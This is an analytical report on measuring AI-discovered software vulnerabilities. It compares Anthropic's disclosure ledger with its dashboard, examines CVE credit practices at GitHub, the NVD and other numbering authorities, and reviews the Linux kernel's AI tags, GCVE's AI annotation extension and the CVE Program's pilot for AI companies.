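The ledger and dashboard figures for fixes probably measure different things. Garrity could count 113 projects among the ledger's 202 fixed findings, and the ledger shows a project's name only after the disclosure window closes. "Fixed" in the ledger therefore seems to mean that a flaw has a patch and Anthropic has published its details. The dashboard also includes patched flaws whose details are still secret.

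This affects the claim that fixes have stalled. In November, VulnCheck reported only 15 new fixes in two months, based on a rise in entries marked fixed from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Poireault's article also uses 217 as the number of flaws fixed, about a third of the dashboard's figure.

Publication had slowed. Anthropic's policy at the time was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so most of the 421 flaws should have been public by late October. Instead, the gap between the two figures grew from 219 to 412. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

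Anthropic has only partly explained why the lists differ, and it has not reconciled the September figures one by one. It now says it lists an identifier only once the disclosure window has closed and the responsible organisation has published the record, which might account for some of the missing CVEs. Repetition could account for some of the GHSAs, because a list arranged by finding would show FreeRDP's three advisories nine times.

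### Who rates a flaw as severe

The severity figures cover findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated. For at least 40% of these, Claude's rating was high or critical and the maintainer's was lower. Garrity suspects Claude was given a generic prompt instead of one written by an expert in rating severity. He adds that outsiders can't determine the cause because the ledger leaves out the measurements behind each rating.

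Anthropic explains that Claude rates a flaw's severity before any maintainer has commented, and that projects have their own rules for severity. In the November dashboard's comparison of 1,868 findings, Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88.0%. Claude rated 77% of the findings high or critical, and the firms rated 76% that way.

This does not settle the disagreement with maintainers, because the firms are a different group of judges. The ratings also matched closely overall but less so for critical findings, where the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 ratings (56%).

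Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity. A tally of severe flaws should likewise use the maintainer's rating where there is one, but many findings don't have one.

### Why some totals fell in November

Three of the dashboard's totals were lower on 2 November than on 2 October: all reports to maintainers, direct reports and acknowledgements. Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones, and it stopped counting these duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

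The statuses in the ledger changed accordingly between the August snapshot, which Garrity used for his September audit, and the November one.

| Status | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| All entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |

EconoTimes notes that the August ledger labelled its two entries "merged", so the rise in duplicates may partly reflect a change in how Anthropic sorted them. VulnCheck's November post gives both 1,654 and 1,670 as the number of duplicates. The smaller number fits the ledger's total.

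Many of the duplicates probably came from direct reports. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. The November total for direct reports is 3,225, and adding the 1,654 duplicates gives 4,879, which is close to the October figure. If this match is not a coincidence, about a third of those reports described a bug that Anthropic had already found, and maintainers had received these duplicates before Anthropic removed them from the count.

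Anthropic labels an entry a duplicate when it repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. An entry that repeats somebody else's discovery is normally withdrawn, or gets a separate "duplicate" verdict on its own page. VulnCheck instead presents the duplicates as fulfilling Garrity's September warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic was still holding its reports.

Other evidence still supports Garrity's warning, including the 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also says that different finders are reporting the same bugs more often as models improve, and gives this as a reason for its new deadlines.

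VulnCheck also suspected a bug in the ledger because the filter for "disclosed" entries returned too many. It returns 5,087, which is 221 more than the 4,866 in the table. The filter probably includes the 217 fixed entries, since Anthropic had reported those flaws too, which leaves a difference of four.

The 4,866 reported findings are almost 13% of the 37,966 candidates and 92% of the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Poireault mistakenly describes them as almost 13% of the 5,276 entries.

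The public lists are likely to grow faster in 2027 even if Claude finds no more flaws than before. For vulnerabilities reported from 1 January, Anthropic will shorten the disclosure window to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. It will also wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch before publishing full details. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

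## The August 2026 census of the credits field

VulnCheck built its April list from CVE records that credited Anthropic, so the list could include only flaws whose CNA had filled in the optional credits field. On 26 August 2026 Anas Mohiuddin Syed posted *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (2026) to a public security mailing list. To measure how often CNAs fill in the field, he checked every CVE record published in a two-week window. Of the 4,889 records, 2,294 (46.9%) had credits.

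CNAs vary widely around the average. Syed reports nine of them separately, and the row for the rest is his totals minus the figures for those nine.

| CNA | Records | With credits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 | 0% |
| Linux kernel | 416 | 0 | 0% |
| MITRE | 86 | 0 | 0% |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 | 57.3% |
| Apache | 96 | 60 | 62.5% |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 | 91.8% |
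| VulDB | 291 | 290 | 99.7% |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 | 100% |
| All other CNAs | 2,034 | 1,086 | 53.4% |
| Total | 4,889 | 2,294 | 46.9% |

VulnCheck, VulDB (a vulnerability database) and WPScan (which catalogues flaws in WordPress software) published 23% of the records but 46% of those with credits.

The census covered only two weeks, so the shares for smaller CNAs could easily change in the next two, but the zeros look more permanent. The kernel team's record for CVE-2025-37899, the flaw that o3 reported, had no credits in 2025, and Microsoft's record for the flaw it credited to XBOW in March 2026 also had none. GCVE's *XBOW* lists three records that credit XBOW, for flaws in Z-Push, PAN-OS and Apache Druid, but not the Microsoft flaw.

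Syed published the census himself and released his scripts, lists of identifiers and the databases' raw responses, so anyone can repeat the count. He also released a tool that checks whether a given CVE has credits in three public databases.

### Credits that GitHub leaves out

GitHub collects credits, shows them on its advisory pages and supplies them to programs that query its advisories. Syed looked at 238 CVE records that GitHub had assigned and whose advisories publicly credited somebody. None of the records had credits. He also checked 302 files that GitHub exports for the same advisories in the OSV database's format, which has its own credits field, and found no credits there either. He doesn't explain why there were more files than CVE records.

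All 238 records had severity scores and weakness categories, which are as optional as credits, so GitHub was exporting more than the bare minimum. But Syed doesn't claim that GitHub withheld credits on purpose. He points out that severity and weakness are ordinary steps in writing a GitHub advisory, while GitHub's instructions describe credits as optional. A program that exported only the fields people always fill in would produce the same pattern.

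A user reported the missing credits to GitHub in January 2023. GitHub replied that March, the same month it adopted the ten credit roles. It said it had left credits out of the files because including them "would have made this epic 2-3x as much work", and that it would return to the task in a later quarter. The report was still open when Syed did his census, more than three years later.

The CVE format itself is no obstacle. Syed found full credits, with roles, on all 18 records from the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which uses a free tool maintained by Red Hat. That is weak evidence of what the change would cost GitHub, though, and Syed didn't try to measure that cost.

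The 2023 complaint concerns the advisory for CVE-2023-22460, a crash in go-ipld-prime, a data-encoding library for the programming language Go. According to Syed, GitHub still returns a credit for the user hacdias when a program requests the advisory. The official CVE record, MITRE's *go-ipld-prime json codec may panic if asked to encode bytes* (2023), has a severity score and a weakness category but no credits. A copy of GitHub's exported file, GCVE's *GHSA-C653-6HHG-9X92* (2023), has no credits either. The entry in the Go project's own vulnerability database, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2023), does credit hacdias.

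Restoring this credit might not identify the finder. GitHub lists hacdias as an "analyst", the label it automatically gives anyone whose edit it accepts, so hacdias may have improved the entry without finding the flaw. Go's entry leaves out the role, so a reader could easily take hacdias for the finder. GitHub's *Giving credit for Security Advisories* noted that maintainers were thanking people for everything from finding a flaw to moral support. Syed's 238 advisories therefore all credit somebody, but not necessarily a finder.

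GitHub's newer records follow the same pattern. In February 2026, GitHub published the record for CVE-2026-26016, a flaw in the game server software Pterodactyl. The copy in GCVE (2026) includes a severity score and two weakness categories, but again no credits.

### Credits that the NVD drops

When a CNA does fill in the credits, the NVD's copy of the record omits them. Syed looked up 43 records with credits in the NVD's programming interface, which other software uses to download NVD data. All 43 were there, but none included credits, not even the 14 that NVD staff had marked as analysed, because the interface has no credits field.

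One example is CVE-2026-41931, a flaw in the website software Vvveb. The project's advisory is on GitHub, but VulnCheck assigned the CVE number. In the copy at GCVE (2026), VulnCheck's record lists two people and VulnCheck itself as finders. The NVD data on the same page lists nobody. If GitHub had assigned the number, the CVE record would probably have had no credits either.

A search of the NVD's data for AI credits would therefore find none, even for CVEs whose original records credit Claude. A model's name could still appear in a link, as "o3" does for CVE-2025-37899. The credits are probably missing from GitHub's central advisory database too, because GitHub imports entries from the NVD feed.

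Syed suggests adding a credits field to the NVD, which would not require changing any existing field. In a follow-up email, Syed (2026) said he would raise this with NIST, which was asking for comments on the database's future.

### Why CNAs leave the field empty

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer who helps run the kernel's CVE team, replied to the census within hours. Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that almost all fields in a CVE record are optional and that most CNAs don't fill in the credits field. One of the reasons he gave was "the amount of squabbling that ensues" when somebody tries. He told Syed to complain to the CNAs or work with the CVE Program to make more fields mandatory.

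Syed agreed that the rules allow a CNA to leave the field empty, and said his post should have made that clear. He added that disputes over credit would explain GitHub's zero better than a limited export program does, and that such disputes were a reason not to make the field mandatory.

He probably conceded too much about GitHub. In the 238 cases he checked, GitHub was already displaying a credit, which it does only after the person accepts. Any dispute over those names should have been settled by then, and GitHub attributed the omission to the amount of work. Disputes are a more plausible explanation when several people report the same flaw and nobody has agreed on how to word the credit. OpenSSL, for example, had to credit eight people for CVE-2026-28389.

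Kroah-Hartman ended the exchange 42 minutes after his first email, writing "Ah, I'm talking to a bot" and saying that he would stop responding (Kroah-Hartman, 2026). He gave no evidence that a model had written Syed's emails. Even if one had, the number of records with credits would be the same, and anyone can check it.

### Why the undercount can't be fixed by multiplying

GitHub, Microsoft, the Linux kernel team and MITRE published 1,510 of the 4,889 records, or about 31%. None of these had any credits, nor did another 1,085 records from other CNAs. A search of the credits field therefore can't find an AI credit in 53% of the records, however many of those flaws AI helped to discover.

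Scaling up a count from records with credits to all records requires assuming that AI-found flaws are equally common in records with and without credits. Under that assumption, if a hypothetical search found 100 AI-credited CVEs among the 2,294 records with credits, dividing by 46.9% would give an estimate of 213 for all 4,889. The table shows how much the total depends on the assumption. Its last three rows use the rate implied by the hypothetical count (4.4%) wherever they don't give another.

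| Assumption about records without credits | AI-found flaws among them | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None are AI-found | 0 | 100 |
| 1% are AI-found at the four CNAs | 62 | 162 |
| The rate is 4.4% everywhere | 113 | 213 |
| 20% are AI-found at the four CNAs | 349 | 449 |

The census gives no way to choose between these rows, because it measured whether records had credits and not how people found the flaws.

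An equal rate is also unlikely, because the CNAs cover different software. GitHub assigns CVE numbers to flaws in open-source projects, whose code anyone can give to a model, while WPScan's records are about WordPress. GHSAs outnumber CVEs by more than two to one in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, so many of its findings went through GitHub advisories. If GitHub also assigns CVE numbers to those flaws, their CVE records will have no credits unless GitHub changes its practice.

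A more careful method would scale up each CNA's records separately. For Red Hat, this would mean multiplying the number of AI credits by about 1.74, since 82 of its 143 records had credits. The result would be reasonable if Red Hat's decision to include credits had nothing to do with whether AI found the flaw. The method fails for the four CNAs with no credits because there is no observed rate to scale up.

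Looking outside the CVE record works better. GitHub's advisories, Microsoft's Security Update Guide and the kernel's change history can supply names that the records lack. This replaces an estimate with actual credits, but it takes longer and still misses flaws where nobody disclosed using a model.

A filled-in credits field may not identify anyone either. GCVE's index of credited names, which covers CVE records and other advisories, lists "Anonymous" as a contributor to 1,129 of them. GCVE's *None* lists three records for a contributor called "None". All of these would count as having credits in a census like Syed's, so his 46.9% is the share of records in which an AI credit could appear. Those records can still describe AI-found flaws without crediting an AI.

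### One contributor under many names

A search finds an AI credit only if it matches the credit's wording. The credits field accepts free text, and GCVE's index treats each different text as a separate person or organisation. One copy of the index has 27,746 "people and organizations", including a full sentence about four Northeastern University researchers reporting a flaw to the company Quanovate Tech. Another entry is "Thanks to Thanks to Yufan You for finding and reporting this issue".

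The eight most common entries that name Claude are all worded differently. The index counts CVE records and other advisories together, so one flaw can appear more than once in these figures.

| Wording of the credit | Records and advisories | Includes "Anthropic"? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (1M context) | 39 | No |
| Seven named researchers "using Claude from Anthropic" | 31 | Yes |
| Alex Gaynor in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research | 29 | Yes |
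| Claude and Ada Logics | 14 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | No |
| The ASF using Claude Agents | 13 | No |
| Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research | 12 | Yes |
| A full sentence beginning "This issue was found using Claude agents" | 8 | No |

These GCVE entries total 160, and 88 of them (55%) don't include the word "Anthropic". A repeat of VulnCheck's April search would miss those 88 unless the word appeared elsewhere in the record. The 31 credits to seven researchers match the 28 Firefox CVEs in VulnCheck's list plus the three that Mozilla published with Firefox 150.

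The credit for CVE-2026-28386, the OpenSSL flaw, names Gaynor but no model. His 29 credits show that he has worked with Claude on many other flaws, so he may well have used it for this one too, but a credit for one flaw is not evidence of how he found another.

Searching for "OpenAI" has similar problems. GCVE returns 38 entries, and the ten most common cover 191 records and advisories. Only 63 of these name an AI tool or model: 59 credit "OpenAI Codex Security (kylebot)" and four credit a version of GPT-5.5 along with its reasoning level. The other 128 name the company, its staff or its partners, so they don't show whether anyone used AI. "OpenAI Security Research" appears twice in the list because one version starts with a stray comma.

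The same person can also appear under more than one entry. An earlier copy at GCVE has separate entries for "Amy Burnett of OpenAI" and "Amy Burnett | OpenAI". It also has two for Paul Bottinelli of the security firm Trail of Bits. Both are full sentences of thanks from Red Hat, and they differ only in punctuation and a word or two.

The search for "OpenAI" misses some of the company's products. GCVE lists "Codex GPT-5.5" and "Codex (GPT-5.5)" as two contributors with one record each, and neither entry includes the company's name. Searching for shorter strings finds more variants but also more false matches. For instance, "Aude" matches Claude but also Matthew Gaudet and Subhash Paudel, who have 43 records and advisories between them.

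Credits with similar wording can also differ in whether they name a model. The security firm Doyensec has nine entries in GCVE's index. One credits its researcher Adrian Denkiewicz "in collaboration with Anthropic Research", and another reads "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". A third contains both versions, one after the other. A program that merged these entries to count Doyensec's work correctly would still have to record where "Claude" appears, because that word is the only evidence in the credit that a model was involved.

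## AI labels in the Linux kernel, GCVE and the CVE Program

A standard label would be easier to count than free-text credits, and in 2026 three groups worked on rules that might have provided one. Linux kernel developers argued over a tag for AI assistance, GCVE published a format for describing AI's part in a vulnerability record, and the CVE Program began letting AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find.

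None of these rules ensures that the public record shows which model found a flaw. The kernel's tag no longer names the model, GCVE's format covers how the record was prepared, and the CVE Program's pilot leaves credits optional.

### "Assisted-by" and "Reported-by"

A Linux kernel change can end with tags such as "Reported-by", which names whoever reported the bug, and "Assisted-by", which discloses that an AI tool helped with the change, for example by writing code. The kernel team's CVE records have no credits, so these tags are the most likely place to find a model's name.

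Levin (2025), in *[PATCH v2] docs*, proposed guidance on AI tools in December 2025, citing a consensus at that year's Maintainers Summit. It asked for the name of the tool and the version of the model, followed by any specialised analysis programs, as in this example:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The tag's stated purpose was to help "track the evolving role of AI in the development process". On 10 March 2026 the developer Bart Van Assche pointed out that checkpatch, the kernel's program for checking changes, flagged the tag as unrecognised.

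Two days later, Theodore Ts'o described a case that the guidance didn't clearly cover. An AI review tool at his workplace had flagged problems in an existing kernel change, and he had written a patch to address them. The patch had no AI-generated code, but its description quoted the tool's findings. Ts'o considered adding "Assisted-by: Gemini:Gemini-3.1-Pro", but he saw a big difference between using AI to find a potential problem and using it to write new code. Levin suggested "Reported-by: Gemini:Gemini-3.1-Pro" instead. Kernel developers already used that tag for syzbot, an automated system that tests the kernel and reports crashes.

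Levin's suggestion comes closest to what is needed to count AI-found flaws, because it names the model and shows that the model found the problem. In May, Mauro Carvalho Chehab took a similar view in a discussion about crediting AI reviewers. He wrote that "Reported-by" applies when a tool finds a real bug in code already in the kernel, whether or not the tool is a language model. If the tool instead comments on a proposed change, the developer can mention that in the message accompanying the next version.

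Chehab saw no need for a special AI tag, because anyone who wanted to show a tool's value could search the change history for its name. His search found 13,140 lines that mentioned Smatch and 4,267 that mentioned Coverity, both conventional bug-finding programs, and 138 that mentioned Sashiko, an AI review tool. The search counted lines, so a change that mentions Smatch on three lines adds three to its total. A mention of Sashiko also doesn't necessarily mean the tool found a bug.

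The comparison with syzbot is also imperfect because syzbot sends its own reports, whereas the kernel's current guidance forbids AI assistants from sending anything themselves. A person therefore always makes the report, so a developer who takes "Reported-by" literally will name that person, as FreeBSD's developer did for CVE-2026-4747.

### The July 2026 debate

On 1 July, Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed replacing the tool and model version with "LLM" (large language model). He objected that the kernel's history had become "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies and their proprietary models. He couldn't see what developers gained from the detail, and asked whether somebody planned to publish statistics on the most popular models.

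Brauner asked this as an objection, but a tally provides roughly these statistics, and they are the best argument for the older form. With a fixed place for the model's name and version, a researcher could have compared the use of different models over time without sorting through dozens of free-text credits. A name would also have helped someone match a kernel fix to an AI company's own list of findings. The label "LLM" makes both impossible unless the developer names the model elsewhere.

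The older form would still have given poor data. Brauner wrote that, apart from core contributors, most people don't care about the rule and won't disclose their use of AI. The names people did give might also have been inaccurate, since even Greg Kroah-Hartman, who defended the tag, had little interest in them. His advice was to "make up a name"; he wanted only a "signal" that somebody was using a language model, so that he could review the work accordingly.

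Kroah-Hartman was responding to a proposal that went further than Brauner's patch. On 2 July, Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed removing the requirement, arguing that the data was flawed and nobody had a clear purpose for it. Kroah-Hartman replied that the tags were already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintains. That is a good reason to keep a warning for reviewers, but the warning doesn't need to name the model the developer used.

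Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule. In a message on 2 July, he suggested leaving the decision to the maintainers of each part of the kernel. That could have produced several local formats, which would have made counting harder than one vague tag does.

Other developers thought the label should describe the model's work. Jori Koolstra, quoted in Lorenzo Stoakes's reply, argued that what a model had done was the important information. He asked whether developers would otherwise have to tag Sashiko and every other AI review tool too. A reviewer might need to read AI-written code more closely than a commit message translated by a model, but "Assisted-by: LLM" covers both.

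Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted a revised version of Brauner's patch on 22 July. He was nervous about applying it without a consensus because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy. At least one maintainer had said they removed "Assisted-by" tags from patches before applying them, and Corbet asked whether the shorter tag would persuade them to stop. He didn't name the maintainer or say how many tags had been removed. A search of the kernel's history would find no tag on those patches, even if the developer had followed the rule.

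Konstantin Ryabitsev replied with a form he had been trying out, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which lists the model's tasks without naming a company. He didn't ask Corbet to include it in the new guidance, but noted that developers could easily instruct their AI tools to add the list.

The table applies these forms to an invented case in which ExampleModel finds a kernel flaw and Ana Ruiz writes the fix by hand.

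| Tag | Names the model? | Shows that the model found the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted-by: ExampleModel:2.0 | Yes | No |
| Assisted-by: LLM | No | No |
| Assisted-by: LLM [triage, tests] | No | No, though the list could include "discovery" |
| Reported-by: ExampleModel:2.0 | Yes | Yes |

By August 2026, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation had adopted Brauner's form and specified "Assisted-by: LLM", at least in linux-next, the tree where developers combine changes for the next release. The document still contains the sentence about tracking AI's evolving role, although the tag now shows much less about that role.

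The same document has a procedure for AI assistants that find bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug. It must then write a fix, test it and commit it with an "Assisted-by" tag. A person reviews the result and decides whether to send it. The procedure doesn't mention "Reported-by", so an AI tool that follows it will record finding a bug with the same tag it would use for writing a new feature.

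Counting kernel CVEs whose fixes have an "Assisted-by" tag would therefore wrongly include flaws that people found themselves and fixed with AI. It could also leave out flaws that AI found and people fixed, such as Heelan's logoff flaw, CVE-2025-37899. If Heelan sent his fix today, he could add "Reported-by: o3", as Levin suggested to Ts'o, but the guidance doesn't call for it.

### GCVE's label for AI-assisted records

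GCVE is a European-led system of vulnerability identifiers. Its member organisations, called GCVE Numbering Authorities (GNAs), assign their own identifiers without needing a central body to issue them. They publish their own records in shared formats so that other people's software can read them.

On 17 May 2026, GCVE added BCP-05-X-01, an optional extension for labelling AI's part in a record (GCVE, 2026). The current version, published on 14 June, has four levels (GCVE, 2026).

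| Level | How the GNA produced the information |
|---|---|
| none | Without AI or automated processing |
| assisted | With help from AI, but a person remained the main author or decision-maker |
| augmented | With AI that substantially added to, changed, classified or summarised it |
| generated | With AI that wrote it, and with little or no human-authored input |

A GNA can apply a level to the whole record or to one field, such as the description. For every level except "none", it should state whether a person reviewed the AI's output fully, partly or not at all. If it knows which model it used, it should name the model, and it can add the version and provider.

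The CVE credits field has no equivalent of these levels. If applied to discovery, the levels could help distinguish Heelan's work with o3, where a person checked the output, from XBOW's claim that its system found a Microsoft flaw autonomously. But GCVE designed the extension for the creation, enrichment and analysis of records, and has no field for how somebody found the flaw.

A flaw found by AI can therefore have the label "none". Suppose that ExampleModel finds the flaw in Examplezip, and Ruiz then studies the code and writes the record herself. Part of the record could look like this:

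```json
{
  "containers": {
    "cna": {
      "credits": [
        { "lang": "en", "value": "Ana Ruiz", "type": "finder" },
        { "lang": "en", "value": "ExampleModel", "type": "tool" }
      ],
      "x_gcve": [
        { "extensions": { "bcp-05-x-01": { "ai_annotations": [
          { "scope": "record", "ai_level": "none" }
        ] } } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The credit and the label are both correct, because ExampleModel helped find the flaw and nobody used AI to prepare the record. If Ruiz had left out the optional credit, "none" would be the only statement about AI in the record, and a reader could easily conclude that a person had found the flaw without AI.

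The boundary is less clear if Ruiz reuses ExampleModel's explanation of the flaw. A GNA that copied the explanation into the description should choose a level other than "none". If Ruiz read the explanation, then wrote her own, one GNA might count the model's work as analysis and choose "assisted", while another might not. The level would depend on how much of the model's explanation ended up in the record, so it would still not reliably show who found the flaw.

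The label can also lead to overcounting of flaws found by AI. GCVE (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to predict a flaw's severity from its description, then adds the prediction and an AI annotation to the record. The extension's example of such an annotation has the level "generated", the review status "none" and the model "VLAI Severity". The record for CVE-2025-37778 could have this same annotation, even though Heelan found the flaw by hand. A search for records labelled "generated" could therefore return many flaws that AI had no part in finding.

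The extension allows custom tags and free-text descriptions, so a GNA could add its own tag for discovery. But unless other GNAs chose the same tag, anyone counting vulnerabilities found by AI would again have to search for several wordings.

GCVE has drafted another extension, BCP-05-X-02, for records that software generates from a patch. The draft of 6 September (GCVE, 2026) includes a field for the model that analysed the patch and a list of credits in the CVE format. If Claude found a flaw and a Qwen model later wrote the record from the patch, "Qwen" would go in the model field and "Claude" could appear only in the credits. The list of credits could also be empty, as it is in GCVE's example.

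Kernel patches may give such software little information about AI's role. If a "Reported-by" line named a model, the software could copy that credit. An "Assisted-by: LLM" line would show only that somebody had used AI, not which model or whether the model had found the flaw.

### The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability coordination at CISA, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By August the programme had a pilot that lets selected companies assign CVE numbers to flaws found through research with their own models. Cerkovnik described the pilot at the Black Hat security conference, as Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reported.

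Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that the CVE Program had granted OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs, and named no other companies. OpenAI already had a separate CNA role for flaws that outsiders report in its own products. OpenAI (2025) described that role in a policy the previous November.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the rules for a six-month pilot, after which the programme will review the pilot and may extend, change or end it. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and check for duplicate or overlapping findings. They should include a proposed fix or another remedy when feasible.

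If ExampleModel's maker were in the pilot, it would first have to check who was responsible for Examplezip. It couldn't assign a number if Examplezip's supplier was itself a CNA. If the project's security policy named another CNA, the company would have to work with that CNA unless its terms prevented this. It would also have to tell the maintainers that they could get a number from any CNA they chose. If the supplier wasn't a CNA, the company could assign a number and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA had done so.

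The 72 hours are a minimum, and the pilot also requires companies to coordinate disclosure and avoid exposing unpatched flaws. Anthropic usually follows a 90-day window, so it would rarely have reason to publish a record on the fourth day.

These limits exclude many of the best-known flaws found by AI. The Linux kernel team, Mozilla, Microsoft and OpenSSL all assign CVE numbers for their own software, so the pilot wouldn't have let Anthropic write the records for its 28 Firefox flaws or OpenAI write the record for the flaw o3 reported. Smaller open-source projects could still choose GitHub, which had published more than 7,000 CVE records in 2026 by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. None of the GitHub records in Syed's August census had credits.

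The pilot's rules don't require a company to say how a flaw was found or to credit the model that found it. They do require the weakness category, the affected versions and a link to the product's code or download. The programme could have required the model's name without changing the record format, since the credits field already has a "tool" role.

Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it clearly labels reports that come from AI-powered discovery. The policy has no similar rule for the credits in a CVE record, so maintainers may learn from a private report that a vulnerability was found with AI, even if the published record doesn't show it.

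Readers could instead check which CNA assigned the number, because every CVE record names the CNA. A record from a pilot participant for somebody else's software would strongly suggest that the company's model had found the flaw. But the record wouldn't show which model, and the company might also assign numbers for its own products. Unless the CVE Program gives OpenAI a separate identity for the pilot, a count of all OpenAI's records would mix flaws its models found with flaws outsiders found in its products.

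The pilot could also increase the number of AI-credited CVEs after August 2026 through better records, even if AI finds no more flaws. The companies can now write some of the records themselves, and they have a commercial reason to name their models, a concern Brauner raised about the kernel's tags. Under the pilot's rules, any qualifying flaw they disclose publicly should also get a CVE, however minor.

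### Credit and the CVE Board

The CVE Program discussed AI discovery of vulnerabilities on 30 July at an online forum for which more than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. According to the notes published by the CVE Program (2026), participants described many more reports, including duplicates and false positives. They ranked the record format among the areas that most needed work, but reached no clear consensus on how far broader changes to the programme should go. The notes contain no proposal for an AI credit type.

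At its meeting on 19 August, the CVE Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within the existing CNA rules, under which credits are optional. It also decided to set up a small group to review scope, duplicates and credit for AI-enabled discovery. The group could recommend adjustments or conclude that no changes were needed.

Credit was not on the agenda or in the action items for the next meeting, on 2 September. Anyone can still propose an AI credit type in the public repository for the record format, according to the CVE Program's *cve schema*. The Quality Working Group would have to reach consensus on the proposal before the Board decided.

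The September meeting may affect counts in another way. The CVE Board discussed CVE records that cover several vulnerabilities, and planned to vote on changing "SHOULD" to "MUST" in the rules that call for one vulnerability per CVE number. It also planned to review known records of this kind.

A strict rule could split Firefox 150's three grouped CVEs into as many as 316, most of them for bugs that Mythos Preview found. But a search for AI credits would still find none of them if Mozilla worded the credits as before.

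### The facts each effort would capture

The table covers the current kernel tag, GCVE's published extension and the CVE Program's pilot. Its entries apply when people follow the rules but add nothing optional, such as a credit for the model.

| Fact about the flaw | Kernel: "Assisted-by: LLM" | GCVE: BCP-05-X-01 | CVE Program: AI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody used AI | Yes, for the change, unless a maintainer removes the tag | Yes, for preparing the record | Suggested by the name of the CNA |
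| Which model | No | Yes, for preparing the record | No |
| AI found the flaw | No | No | Suggested by the name of the CNA |
| How much of the discovery AI did | No | No | No |
| A person checked the AI's work | Required, but not part of the tag | Yes, for the content of the record | Required, but the record need not show it |
| Somebody else also found the flaw | No | No | Companies must check, but the record need not show it |

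## VulnCheck's 1,061 AI-attributed flaws and Epoch AI's count of severe CVEs

Because no label reliably marks AI-found flaws, researchers studying their effects must choose what to count. In July 2026, VulnCheck checked how many AI-attributed flaws attackers had exploited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counted every severe CVE from 21 large software organisations, whoever found it, and compared the months before and after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

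VulnCheck's method depends on someone disclosing AI's role in finding each flaw. Epoch AI's count of severe CVEs doesn't require that disclosure, but it could rise for reasons other than AI.

### Where the 1,061 flaws came from

VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 counts 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Fourteen (1.3%) were known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning there was evidence that attackers had used them. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, compares this with 1.4% for all CVEs and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

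He combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, which had 40 entries in April, with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which launched while he was building his. VulnCheck doesn't give Berkeley's rules for including a flaw, the length of either list, or the number of flaws that appear on both.

The report says that 126 CVEs had come from Anthropic's findings. If those made up Garrity's whole list, Berkeley's list supplied at least 935 of the 1,061 flaws, or 88%, so its unstated rules matter much more than his. Overlap between the lists matters less. Garrity writes that he "consolidated" them, which suggests that he merged duplicates. Even if he only added the totals, leaving as few as 935 different flaws, the exploited share would be no more than 1.5%.

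The exploited flaws give some idea of what Berkeley's list includes. VulnCheck names eleven affected products: Windows, the Linux kernel, BeyondTrust, Chef, OpenClaw, ChanCMS, Slider Future, ProFTPD, GeoServer, Apache ActiveMQ and Ghost. It attributes only the Ghost flaw to Anthropic, so the other 13 flaws presumably came from Berkeley. The ActiveMQ flaw is probably the one that Naveen Sunkavally found with Claude. The BeyondTrust flaw is probably CVE-2026-1731, which an AI agent called Hacktron found, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

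Berkeley therefore seems to include flaws found by independent researchers and smaller companies. The products don't show whether Berkeley requires a credit in the CVE record, accepts a finder's blog post, or counts flaws where AI only helped write the report.

### What 14 cases can show

Fourteen is a small number, and chance alone could easily have made it ten or twenty. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard formula, Wilson's, is:

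`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

Here p is 14/1,061, n is 1,061 and z is 1.96, which gives an interval from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The interval includes 1.4%, but also rates just over half as high and one and a half times as high. Garrity would have needed about 2,500 flaws to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rate one and a half times the average.

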